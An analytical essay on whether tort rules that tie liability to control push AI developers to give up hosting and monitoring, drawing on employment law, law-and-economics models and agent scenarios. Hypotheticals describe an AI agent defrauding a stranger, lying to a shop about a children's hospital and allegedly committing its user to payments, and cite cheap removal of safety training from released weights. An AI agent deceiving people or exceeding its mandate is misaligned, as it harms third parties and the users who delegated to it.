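# Does Tying Legal Responsibility to Control Reward AI Developers for Giving It Up?

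## How the law uses control to decide who pays

Tort law determines when someone who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. Often several people or companies contributed to the harm, and courts commonly choose among them by asking who directed the activity that went wrong, or could have directed it. A control test is any legal rule that makes a party's liability depend on whether it controlled, or could have controlled, whoever or whatever caused the harm.

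Control tests matter for artificial intelligence because a developer (the firm or group that trains a model and decides how others get it) can choose how much control to keep. It can run the model on its own computers, watch how people use it and switch it off when something goes wrong. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot monitor or switch off the copies. If control brings liability, a developer might reduce its liability by giving up control, and the public would lose whatever protection that control gave. Whether this happens is an open question, and many people think control is the right basis for responsibility anyway. The rules are much older than computers, and the workplace is the easiest place to see how they operate.

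### Employers and contractors

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue both the driver and the bakery, even if the bakery chose a good driver, trained him well and kept the van in order. This is vicarious liability, which makes someone liable for another person's wrong because of their relationship, even if they weren't at fault themselves. According to H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter in an open law casebook, the cyclist must prove that the driver was negligent, was the bakery's employee and was doing his job at the time. If he had taken the van on a personal trip, the bakery would usually owe nothing.

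Now suppose the bakery pays an outside courier who picks his own hours, van and route. The courier is an independent contractor, someone who agrees to deliver a result and chooses the means, and a hirer is usually not vicariously liable for a contractor's wrongs. In the casebook's example, a shop owner sets a clerk's hours and tells him how to work, while an electrician who comes to fix the lights brings his own tools and decides how to do the job. In a railroad case described in Holland (2017), the Illinois Supreme Court gave the usual reason for not holding hirers liable, which is that they don't control the details of the work and so are badly placed to prevent carelessness.

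Telling the two apart is harder than in these examples. American courts lean on the Restatements, summaries of case law published as guidance by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics. The 1958 Restatement of agency law defines an employee as someone whose physical conduct at work is subject to the employer's "control or right to control". It then adds ten factors, including who supplies the tools, how much skill the job takes and whether pay is by the hour or by the job. The newer, shorter definition, in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), covers anyone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work.

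The contractor rule gives firms a reason to prefer contractors. Carlson (2018), in *Employment by Design*, points out that a firm pays for torts an employee commits on the job even if the firm was not at fault, but pays for a non-employee's torts only if its own negligence contributed. He says this gives firms a motive to label workers contractors whenever they have a plausible argument for it.

The Massachusetts judge Wendlandt wrote in a 2020 opinion that the exceptions to the rule are so numerous that they have eroded it. A company can still be liable for a contractor's actions under apparent authority, which applies when the company's own conduct leads a customer to believe that the contractor is acting for it. A federal jury relied on this doctrine when it ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a passenger who alleged that her driver sexually assaulted her, as JURIST's *Uber ordered to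 pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* reports.

Amazon, for example, contracts out delivery work but still monitors it closely. The drivers use Amazon-branded vans but work for small companies that Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts* (2025), a Georgia jury in August 2024 awarded $16.2 million to a boy whom a contract driver had hit, and put 85% of the fault on Amazon. The argument that Amazon had control rested partly on an app called Mentor, which grades drivers on safety. The jury also found Amazon negligent about the driver's training, so it is hard to say how much the app alone mattered.

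A similar dispute arose in a Massachusetts case in which a jury awarded $56 million in July 2026 to a 78-year-old man after a delivery driver allegedly fell asleep and hit his car head-on. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) reports that Amazon at first denied vicarious liability but accepted liability a week before trial, so the jury decided only the damages. According to Sweeney Merrigan's *Amazon Delivery Accident Lawsuit*, a page by the victim's lawyers, they argued that drowsiness alerts from the van's camera system showed how much control Amazon had over the driver, and Amazon called the alerts irrelevant. In both cases, lawyers used a crash-prevention tool to argue that the company should pay for a crash.

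Timothy Lytton, a law professor at Georgia State University, told the ABA Journal that companies like Amazon and Uber face a dilemma. They save money by insisting that drivers are contractors, but they also want consistent service, which requires control over how drivers work. That control increases the companies' risk of being held liable.

### What courts mean by control

"Control" can mean at least three things, and courts do not all look at the same one. The right to control is legal authority to direct how others do something, whether or not anyone uses that authority. Exercised control is direction or supervision that actually took place. Oversight capacity is a developer's practical ability to monitor, restrict, correct or shut off its system after others begin using it.

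In *Ayala v. Antelope Valley Newspapers, Inc.* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that whether newspaper carriers were employees depended mainly on how much right the newspaper had to direct their work. It faulted the trial judge for focusing on differences in how the newspaper had used that right. Under this approach, a company gains little by leaving its right to control unused and has to give up the right to avoid being treated as an employer.

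Other courts care more about what the company did. Reed's *"Controlling employer" under OSHA is not sufficient control under section 414* (2025) quotes section 414 of the Restatement of Torts, which requires a hirer who keeps control over part of a contractor's work to use that control with reasonable care. A North Carolina plaintiff made a similar argument against Texasgulf, which had hired a contractor for excavation and welding, after one of the contractor's workers died, but the appeals court rejected it. IADC's *Liability for Injuries to Subcontractors*, a survey from an association of defense lawyers, reports that the court cited testimony that Texasgulf did not supervise the work, take part in it or "police" it. The court also said that merely checking that a contractor keeps to its agreement does not make the hirer liable, so a company does not have to stop all monitoring to avoid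 liability. Some courts accept either kind of proof. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), the Arizona court explained that when one firm lends a worker to another, judges typically ask whether the lender exercised actual control or retained a right to it.

Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that courts should focus on whether a company could monitor and punish the other party, and should treat surveillance tools and online platforms as stronger evidence of liability. A company that had the tools and ignored them would then be no better off than one that used them.

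These differences determine how a company can avoid paying. If a court looks at exercised control, the company can stop supervising. If the court looks at the right to control, the company has to give up that right in practice as well as on paper. If the court looks at the capacity to control, the company has to lose that capacity, and the surest way for an AI developer to do that is to publish the model.

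### The main kinds of liability

Besides vicarious liability, developers can face liability for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, which requires no employment relationship. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Control still matters in negligence because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on what the developer was able to do.

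Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm no matter what precautions they took. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite nearby and a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand.

Product liability requires the makers and sellers of defective products to pay for the harm those products cause. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the 1998 Restatement judges a product's design by weighing risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to the strict liability that product law is known for. Product liability may not cover AI models, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan.

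Secondary liability is liability for helping, encouraging or profiting from someone else's infringement or other wrong. A typical case is a website that makes money from its users' illegal copies of films. A safe harbor is a legal provision that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbor for AI developers who opt into certification by private bodies under government oversight. It would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

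### What an AI developer can keep or give away

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. Whoever has them can run the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and offer a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers and which people reach over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), such a developer can monitor usage, limit how heavily people use the model, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Ramakrishnan notes that it can also ask for proof of age or profession before unlocking some abilities. The developer can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.

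When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run or alter the model without the developer. Toh and Jain observe that the developer then loses all of those powers over the downloaded copy. The new holder can also remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Three imaginary developers illustrate the differences. The chatbot developer hosts a chatbot, runs automated checks on conversations and has staff review the ones that look dangerous. The agent developer hosts an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. A customer gives the agent a task and permission once, and it then works for hours or days with almost no one watching. The weights developer publishes its model's weights and has no further contact with the people who download them.

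| Kind of control | Chatbot developer | Agent developer | Weights developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Decides who may use the model | Decides who may use the agent | Decides only whether and how to publish |
| Usage monitoring | Watches, and acts on what it finds | Could watch, but seldom does | None |
| Updates | Can change the model for everyone | Can change the agent for everyone | Can publish a new version, but old copies stay in use |
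| Account removal | Yes | Yes | No accounts to remove |
| Shutdown | Yes | Yes, though perhaps after the agent has acted | No |
| Instructions to the model | Writes the standing instructions | Writes them, but the agent picks its own steps | Can suggest some, which anyone can replace |

The agent developer is a harder case because it has nearly all the control that the chatbot developer has but uses less of it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort rules on agents, describes agents like the program OpenClaw, which activate on a schedule and act across several channels. A single permission prompt at setup does little once such an agent has been acting for a while. One of the failures that prompted the proposal involved a personal agent that allegedly committed its user to major sponsorship payments. The proposal also treats a user who makes an informed choice to switch on an autonomous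 mode as having relaxed their own control, which a developer would presumably raise in court.

Still, the agent developer has kept its right to control and most of its oversight capacity, and it could start supervising at any time. The weights developer cannot undo its release. It may keep a limited legal right to control if its license forbids certain uses, but it has no practical way to detect or stop a breach. Many real arrangements fall between these two cases, such as when a developer gives full weights to trusted researchers and offers the public only a hosted version.

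### The case for tying responsibility to control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing software Drupal, defends tying responsibility to control in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). People, not the model, decide at different stages what data it can reach and which tools it can use. So the developer should answer for training, testing and the decision to release, the company that builds a product should answer for the permissions it gives the model, and the user should answer for deliberate misuse. On this view, a developer that publishes its model's weights is not evading responsibility when it declines to pay for a stranger's badly built product, because it had no say in that product, but it remains responsible for what it chose to publish.

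Economic arguments lead to a similar conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 work on accident law for the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on investment incentives around AI agents, likewise favors placing liability on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, relies less on control, arguing that people who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences of that choice.

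I find no mystery in why this appeals to judges.

One argument for making a bakery pay for its driver's accidents is that the bakery can train the driver, while a passing stranger cannot. This argument is weaker when a company chooses how much control it will have, which is the main economic criticism of control tests. *Data Governance* itself warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. A developer that gives up control of a model it could have kept on its own computers looks much like such a party. *Delegation Rights* partly avoids the problem because it would hold an agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs, which would discourage providers from choosing not to monitor their agents.

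### Three claims to test

People who say that control tests reward developers for letting go are making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that giving up control lowers a developer's legal exposure. Statutes and court decisions can settle this, and the answer may differ from rule to rule. The weights developer might escape vicarious liability and still face a negligence claim for publishing carelessly. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability for open-source AI should not depend on openness, because ordinary tort principles do not excuse people who cause harm while giving something away. If courts agree, publishing weights protects a developer less than it seems to. The agent developer can still switch the agent off, so it would have to persuade a court that the agent acted on its own and that this affects liability.

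Even if giving up control reduces developers' liability, they have many other reasons to do it. Ramakrishnan notes that open release lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings, may reduce the dominance of a few large companies and could spread American models abroad. An agent that needs little supervision is also more convenient for the customer. Liability may also fail to make a company give up control. Cameras were still monitoring Amazon's contractors' drivers in November 2024, three months after the Georgia verdict. Better evidence that liability drives developers' decisions would be developers who changed course when the law changed, or documents in which they linked a release decision to liability.

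The remaining claim is that harm rises as a result. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on hosted models "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they still give substantial protection, and he also counts outside safety research among the benefits of open release. Oversight protects people only if it works and somebody uses it, so the size of the loss depends on what the developer was doing with its control beforehand. If the chatbot developer published its weights, its users would lose a working system of checks, but much less protection would be lost if an agent developer that never opened its logs did the same.

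## When a control test discourages control: the economic theory

The argument that control tests reward giving up control comes from economists studying ordinary firms and their workers. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) make it most directly in *Beyond master-servant*, where they criticize the contractor rule for discouraging firms from taking control.

A firm can get careful work from someone by directing the work, which means setting the procedure, watching and correcting mistakes. It can also hire an outsider and rely on the contract, for example by paying a bonus for a clean safety record. Directing the work is sometimes a much cheaper way to prevent accidents. But it makes the worker look like an employee, so some firms will avoid it even when it would prevent more harm than it costs.

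A firm that has avoided liability by giving up control also has little reason to use its contract to encourage safety. If a $10,000 safety bonus would prevent $50,000 of injuries to strangers, the firm would bear the whole cost and the strangers would get the benefit.

The contractor's own liability can fill this gap only if he is able to pay the damages a court would award. A contractor who expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them and will charge more for dangerous work. Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, describes the same effect among employees, who demand higher wages for risky jobs if they can pay judgments in full. The employer then bears the cost anyway. A judgment-proof contractor, one who is too poor or too hard to reach to pay damages, has no such cost to pass on. Arlen and MacLeod conclude that the rule encourages firms to hire such contractors.

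Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, describes a real case at a gas station that Cities Service leased to an operator. The operator poured gasoline into a hot carburetor, the can caught fire, and he threw it onto a man, who suffered severe burns. He was the eleventh person to run the station in less than seven years. He had little or no insurance and filed for bankruptcy about eight months later. Cities Service owned the land, the building and the main equipment, so the victim could not reach those assets through a claim against the operator. The company had also cut his rent to a dollar a month for a time and guaranteed him $335 a month for three months. An appeals court still held in 1965 that he was an independent contractor because he ran the station from day to day, and Cities Service paid nothing.

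Sykes thinks the arrangement was profitable partly because neither side would have to pay for accidents. That is plausible, but a failing station might attract operators with little money anyway, and one case can't show why the company chose this arrangement. A study of industrial pollution tests part of the theory more systematically. The parallel with AI is also loose, because Cities Service had a contract with its operator and earned money from him, while a developer that publishes model weights often doesn't know who downloads them. The claim that firms avoid control because it brings liability applies to AI most easily.

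### A worked example

Suppose a model could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. The annual chance of this is 2% if nobody monitors the model and 0.5% if its developer keeps control and monitors it. Monitoring costs $0.5 million a year. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

Without monitoring, the expected harm is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year. Monitoring reduces the expected harm to $0.5 million but costs another $0.5 million, for a total of $1 million. Society is therefore $1 million a year better off if the developer monitors. Whether the developer is better off depends on who pays for accidents.

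| Liability rule | Yearly cost of keeping control and monitoring | Yearly cost of letting go | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a developer with control pays | $1m | $0 | Lets go |
| The developer pays whether or not it has control | $1m | $2m | Keeps control |
| Negligence, with monitoring as reasonable care | $0.5m | $2m | Keeps control |

Under the first rule, a pure control test, a developer that keeps control pays $1 million for monitoring and the accidents that still happen. If it kept control but skipped the monitoring, it would pay $2 million. If it gives up control, it pays nothing and the victims bear $2 million. Giving up control therefore saves the developer $1 million but raises the combined cost to developer and victims from $1 million to $2 million.

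Under the second rule, the developer pays for all the harm its model does, so it chooses the option that costs society least. Under negligence, a developer that monitors has taken reasonable care and pays only for the monitoring, while victims bear the remaining $0.5 million of expected harm.

The $2 million in the last row is correct only if courts would treat giving up the ability to monitor as a failure of reasonable care. If they held the developer liable only for accidents that monitoring would have prevented, giving up control would cost $1.5 million, and the developer would still keep it. But a court might reason that a developer with no ability to monitor had no duty to do so. Giving up control would then cost nothing, and a negligence rule would work just like a control test.

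Real rules will often fall between full liability and none. Let q be the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for after giving up control. Giving up control then costs 2q million dollars a year, while keeping it costs $1 million, as in the first two rows. The developer therefore keeps control only if q is greater than 50%. At 40%, giving up control costs $0.8 million, so the developer gives it up. A rule can therefore encourage developers to give up control even when it makes them pay for a substantial share of the harm.

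Control can also be worth money in itself, for example because a hosted model brings in subscription fees. Let v be this commercial value in millions of dollars a year. Keeping control now costs 1 − v, and the developer keeps it only if

q > (1 − v) / 2

If control is worth $0.4 million a year, the threshold falls from 50% to 30%. If it is worth more than $1 million, the developer keeps control even if giving it up would remove all liability. Control can also have negative value. A developer that gains $0.5 million a year from publishing, perhaps because outsiders improve its model for free, keeps control only if q exceeds 75%. Once that gain reaches $1 million, the developer has no reason to keep control even under full liability. If the gain reflects real benefits rather than costs moved onto someone else, society does at least as well when the developer gives up control.

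### Being able to watch

Sykes asks more generally when one party should pay for another's wrongs. He begins with a worker who can pay any judgment in full and can bargain cheaply with the employer. The two will agree on who bears the loss, regardless of who is first held liable. An employer who has to pay the victim can get the worker to promise repayment, and a worker who has to pay can ask the employer for protection against the loss. The legal rule matters when the worker can't pay or when such agreements are expensive to write and enforce.

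In those situations, Sykes thinks a lot depends on how easily the employer can see whether the worker is being careful. If it can see this easily, it can order precautions and fire anyone who ignores them, so making it pay for accidents clearly improves matters. If it can't, it has to tie rewards and penalties to whether an accident happens, and larger penalties won't deter a worker whom an accident would bankrupt anyway. Even then, Sykes expects that making the employer pay usually helps when workers can't, because a business that has to cover its accidents won't grow larger than its true costs justify. He is much less sure that it helps when workers can pay and contracts are expensive.

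This analysis is based on the observation that would be worthwhile if the employer were liable, whether or not the employer actually observes anything. Sykes therefore objects to a test based on the control a contract grants, since a firm could escape liability by agreeing not to control the worker. He also found that judges in gas station cases relied on facts with little connection to accidents, such as who set the opening hours or whether the contract required clean restrooms. In one survey of about 60 such cases, courts held in roughly two-thirds of them that the operator was an independent contractor.

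By this standard, a developer that hosts an AI agent and rarely monitors it should be liable, provided that monitoring is cheap. A developer that has published its model's weights is harder to classify. It can't observe downloaded copies, but it could have observed the model if it had kept the weights private and run the model on its own computers. The answer depends on whether a court considers the developer's ability to observe the model on the day of the accident or on the day of the release.

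A control test discourages only the kinds of control that courts count when they assign liability, which complicates the theory. American health insurers, for example, took a great deal of control over medical care and bore little liability for it. In *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, Arlen and MacLeod study insurers that review doctors' proposed treatments and refuse to pay for those they consider unnecessary. Arlen and MacLeod cite research finding that in 1997 only 2% of health plans still left treatment decisions to doctors. Yet the insurers usually escaped liability for doctors' mistakes, because most of the doctors were independent contractors, and federal law generally protected the insurers when their own refusals were negligent.

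In Arlen and MacLeod's model, more control by the insurer always lowers the quality of treatment, although some control is still worthwhile because it saves money. Control doesn't necessarily make AI safer either, since a developer could keep control of a model to protect its revenue and do very little monitoring. Arlen and MacLeod still favor making insurers liable for doctors' negligence, because they find that this works as well as suing the doctors when doctors can pay, and better when they can't.

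### Defendants who cannot pay

All this assumes that a liable developer can pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm will take precautions as if the harm were only $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Companies can be in the same position, as in Shavell's example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

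Suppose the developer in the worked example has $30 million and its liability doesn't depend on control. If it gives up control, it faces a 2% chance of losing everything, an average loss of $0.6 million a year. If it keeps control and monitors, it pays $0.5 million for the monitoring and faces a 0.5% chance of losing everything, for an average total of $0.65 million. It therefore gives up control, even though doing so doesn't reduce its liability. With these numbers, a developer needs assets of more than about $33 million before full liability makes monitoring worthwhile.

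Negligence gives developers somewhat more reason to keep control because, in Shavell's explanation, reasonable care removes liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. The $30 million developer would monitor, since monitoring costs $0.5 million and giving up control costs $0.6 million. The threshold falls to $25 million, but a startup with $10 million would give up control under either rule.

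Other economists dispute how general negligence's advantage is. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, argues that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money rather than effort. In the worked example, monitoring costs money and negligence still performs better, so the ranking seems to depend on details such as whether the developer's only choice is to monitor or not. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers whose victims don't sue, and dispute that negligence generally eases either problem.

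The second kind of injurer may matter more for published weights, because even a rich developer has little to fear from liability if nobody can prove which model caused the harm.

Insurance won't necessarily solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself, so he may prefer to go without. Shavell notes that coverage can also make a customer less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful he is. Insurers could in principle inspect how a developer monitors a hosted model, but once the weights are public, the developer does no monitoring for them to inspect.

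### Monitoring that creates evidence

Developers may also avoid monitoring because of what it uncovers. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare ways of making companies pay for wrongs committed by their employees. They distinguish preventive measures, which make a wrong harder or less rewarding to commit, from policing measures, which make it more likely that someone will discover and punish it. Locking up a pharmaceutical warehouse is mostly preventive, while recording brokers' phone calls at a securities firm is a policing measure.

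Strict liability works well for prevention, because a company that pays for all its wrongs will look for the cheapest ways to avoid them. It works less well for policing. Recording brokers' calls deters some of them from lying to customers, which saves the firm money. But other brokers will lie anyway, and the recordings will help their customers win in court. Arlen and Kraakman call this a perverse effect and argue that it can lead firms to give up policing entirely.

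In the worked example, suppose again that the developer is rich and the rule ignores control, but that victims can trace harm to the developer in only a quarter of cases without its monitoring records, and in every case with them. If it doesn't monitor, it expects to pay a quarter of $2 million, or $0.5 million. If it does, it expects to pay $0.5 million for monitoring and $0.5 million in damages, so it stops monitoring. Doubling the damages wouldn't change that decision, because expected damages would rise to $1 million either way and monitoring would still cost an extra $0.5 million.

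Removing control from the legal test may not stop developers from giving it up, as long as monitoring produces the evidence that makes them pay. The effect also depends on the kind of oversight. A filter that blocks dangerous requests without recording them is preventive. A log of conversations that staff review is closer to policing, and strict liability would give the developer less reason to keep it, although many real tools do both.

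This argument has limits. Arlen and Kraakman are mainly concerned with deliberate wrongdoing that employees try to hide, and they accept that the perverse effect disappears when the company's responsibility is obvious anyway. People who use a chatbot often have their own copy of the conversation. Logs might also help a developer by showing that a user caused the harm on purpose. The perverse effect should be larger when an agent has acted through many channels and only the developer could reconstruct what happened.

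Liability based on a duty to monitor avoids the problem, since a company that has done its duty doesn't pay for what its monitoring reveals. But the company then doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixture, in which companies that carry out their policing duties pay less but still pay something.

### How well the assumptions hold

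Under the pure control test, the developer escapes liability by giving up control, but the loss may fall on someone who can bargain with it. Suppose the law then makes the deployer, the company that uses the model in a product, liable instead. The deployer expects to pay $2 million a year, while keeping control would cost the developer $1 million. If the deployer pays the developer $1.5 million to host and monitor the model, both are better off and the developer keeps control, so the test does no harm.

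This works only if the deployer can pay for accidents itself. A deployer with $20 million faces an expected loss of just $0.4 million and won't offer more than that. The developer also has nobody to bargain with if thousands of strangers download the model.

Customers may also put some pressure on developers. Sykes notes that well-informed customers pay less for a service that might injure them, so the firm bears the cost of its carelessness through lower prices. Bystanders can't do this because they don't buy anything, and even customers may not be able to do it well. Arlen and MacLeod (2003), in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations*, argue that market pressure alone won't get patients the best care, even when they anticipate the risks, because a contract can't specify everything that doctors and insurers do after the patient signs. A company that buys access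 to a hosted model would similarly struggle to check how carefully the developer reviews suspicious activity.

Reputation could replace liability in some cases, and Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that the market sometimes makes a company bear the full cost of a wrong. But concern for its reputation would discourage a developer from giving up control only if people blamed it for what others did with its published weights. People might well blame it more for harm on its own service, which carries its name, and reputation would then make control less attractive.

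Revenue is probably the strongest reason to doubt that control tests change developers' behavior much. In the example, a developer that earns more than $1 million a year from keeping control will keep it under any of the rules. Established companies that sell access to their models may earn far more than the equivalent threshold. If so, the theory applies mostly to developers that earn little from hosting or expect liability to be large compared with what they earn.

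Hosting revenue does much less to deter a developer from neglecting supervision than from releasing its weights. If courts consider only exercised control, the agent developer can stop supervising its agent and still collect fees for hosting it. Its revenue is the same whether or not it supervises, so v drops out of the comparison and the threshold returns to 50%.

Nobody knows what q is for AI, so developers have to guess. Van Loo argues that outsourcing shields companies from liability less often than people believe, which suggests that q may be well above zero in other industries. A developer that sees a 60% chance of paying nothing and a 40% chance of paying for everything has a q of 40% and would give up control, unless it is especially afraid of having to pay for everything.

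Uncertainty also affects developers that keep control. Under negligence, a developer that monitors is supposed to pay only $0.5 million, and it keeps control if q is above 25%. If courts sometimes wrongly find its monitoring careless, its expected cost rises towards $1 million and the threshold rises towards 50%. Vague standards of care can therefore encourage developers to give up control even if judges never mention control.

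### The case for keeping the control test

Economists also have reasons to support control tests. Shavell writes that extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer's actions. Holding someone liable for an accident they can't prevent mostly transfers money from one party to another, and lawsuits are an expensive way to transfer it.

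Sykes gives the example of a customer who slips while shopping for food at a rural store that sells groceries and some gasoline. Making the oil company pay would be as inefficient as making the bakery that supplies the store's bread pay. Every supplier would have to investigate the store's finances, negotiate over accidents and prepare for lawsuits, and the owner might become less careful because others would share the cost. He also defends a rule that makes someone who hires an excavator liable if there is no fence around the hole, but not if a worker building the fence drops a hammer on a passerby. The hirer can easily check for a fence but can't supervise how each worker handles a hammer.

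Liability can also prevent useful releases. Suppose a university laboratory wants to publish a small model that it could never have afforded to host. The laboratory would gain $0.3 million from the release, outside researchers would gain $5 million, and the expected harm is $2 million. The release would be worth $3.3 million to society, but a laboratory that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1.7 million and wouldn't publish. Liability wouldn't lead to any monitoring either, because the laboratory had no way to monitor.

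This argument depends on the outside benefits being large. If other researchers gained only $1 million, the release would do more harm than good, and preventing it through liability would be the right result. The problem arises because a developer that gives a model away might have to pay for all the harm the model does, even though it can't charge for most of the benefits.

The laboratory is also less helpless than the bakery that supplies the store, because before publishing the model it could have tested it for dangerous abilities, removed some of them or chosen to publish a weaker version. Liability could give the laboratory a reason to take these steps, even though it could do nothing about the copies after publication.

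## What existing law says about autonomous agents

A company that hosts an AI agent can stop monitoring it and still collect fees. Matthew Oliver warned in 2021 that agency law could reward this. He argued that if people are liable only for agents they control, operators of AI programs could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate" (quoted in Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). Few courts have faced the question. The rules they would probably apply protect companies less than Oliver feared, but leave some victims with nobody to sue.

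### An errand that ends in fraud

Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an AI agent onto the web to buy party supplies. While shopping, the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Suppose the agent also gets a discount from a shop by falsely saying it is buying for a children's hospital. The stranger and the shop have both lost money to the same agent, but their legal positions differ.

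Vicarious liability would help people harmed by an AI agent most, because they wouldn't have to prove that the user or the developer was at fault. But they would first have to show that the software was an agent in the legal sense. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software can't consent. An official comment in the Restatement also excludes software, calling computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

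That comment may become outdated. Kolt notes that the drafters qualified it with "at present" and cited one article in support but none of the earlier work that disagreed. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Kolt also cites, suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. On their view, a more independent agent would make vicarious liability more likely, the reverse of what Oliver feared.

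If a court did treat the software as an employee, the shop would have a good claim, because employers are liable for wrongs within the scope of employment and the lie about the hospital helped the agent do its errand. The stranger's claim is much weaker, because the scope of employment excludes "an independent course of conduct" that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine badly to cover that fraud. Supervision hardly matters to this test, so a user who ignored the agent all day is in nearly the same position as one who checked on it every hour.

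Even if the developer tested the agent badly, the stranger may not win a negligence claim, because people generally have no duty to avoid carelessly causing others purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, accountants prepared a careless audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. The court rejected the negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

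Ramakrishnan compares the developer of a fraudulent agent to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the market. Someone buys shares because of its remarks and loses money. The trader isn't liable for the loss, even if he could have foreseen it, and under current doctrine the developer isn't liable for losses caused by the agent's fraud either.

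He thinks this result is plainly wrong. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, partly because many developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior. Until courts adopt something like this, a developer may owe the stranger nothing, however closely it monitors its agent. The developer then gains no legal advantage by giving up control, but liability for this kind of loss also gives it no reason to spend money on monitoring.

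### The agent as a tool

The Restatement's comment leads to the simplest reading, in which an AI agent is a tool and its acts are the acts of whoever uses it. If the agent orders 200 paper plates, the user has ordered 200 paper plates. The user can't blame the agent's autonomy, because the law treats the user as the only one who acted.

This works well for purchases and less well for wrongs that require a guilty mind. Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the party's host had no idea what the agent was saying. The shop would have to argue that the user or the developer was careless, which raises the problem of purely financial loss again. If the agent had injured someone, that person could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a lack of supervision would probably strengthen it, because leaving a dangerous tool running unattended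 is a familiar kind of carelessness.

### The agent as an employee

Some scholars would go further and make users and developers vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan's example is a 2020 article in which Anat Lior compares AI systems to employees. The shop could then recover damages without proving that anyone was careless, which Ramakrishnan accepts is a real advantage.

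Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes something similar for corporations but makes control a requirement. An algorithm counts as a company's employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. A company that hosts a profitable agent benefits from it, but if the company seldom intervenes, it could argue that it doesn't exercise substantial control. That argument succeeds only if control means actually intervening, rather than having the power to intervene.

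The Restatement's comments support defining control as the power to intervene. A principal who fails to use a right of control still has it, and all employers retain such a right, "however infrequently exercised". Chang (2026) relies on these comments in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on hiring software. A developer that can rewrite its agent's instructions or shut it down would find it hard to deny having this kind of control.

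Diamantis also writes that some corporations are already automating parts of their business to limit their liability. This would be evidence that liability influences how companies use software. But a company could replace people with algorithms and still supervise the algorithms closely.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to the employee approach is that courts would judge the model's behavior when they should judge the company's. Some abilities, such as attacking computer systems, have legitimate uses but could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. The developer of a model with such an ability could train it to refuse whenever a conversation shows signs of bad intent. Or the developer could verify users' identities, using separate software and manual checks by staff, and give those who pass a version that helps readily whatever the conversation looks like.

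Even if the identity checks would prevent more harm than refusals would, a developer that is vicariously liable for its model's own "negligence" has some reason to choose refusals, because a model that refuses suspicious requests looks careful. If the model instead helps everyone who has passed the check and an impostor gets through, it will look careless, because a careful person in its place would have noticed the warning signs. The developer would have to pay for that apparent carelessness, however good its checks were.

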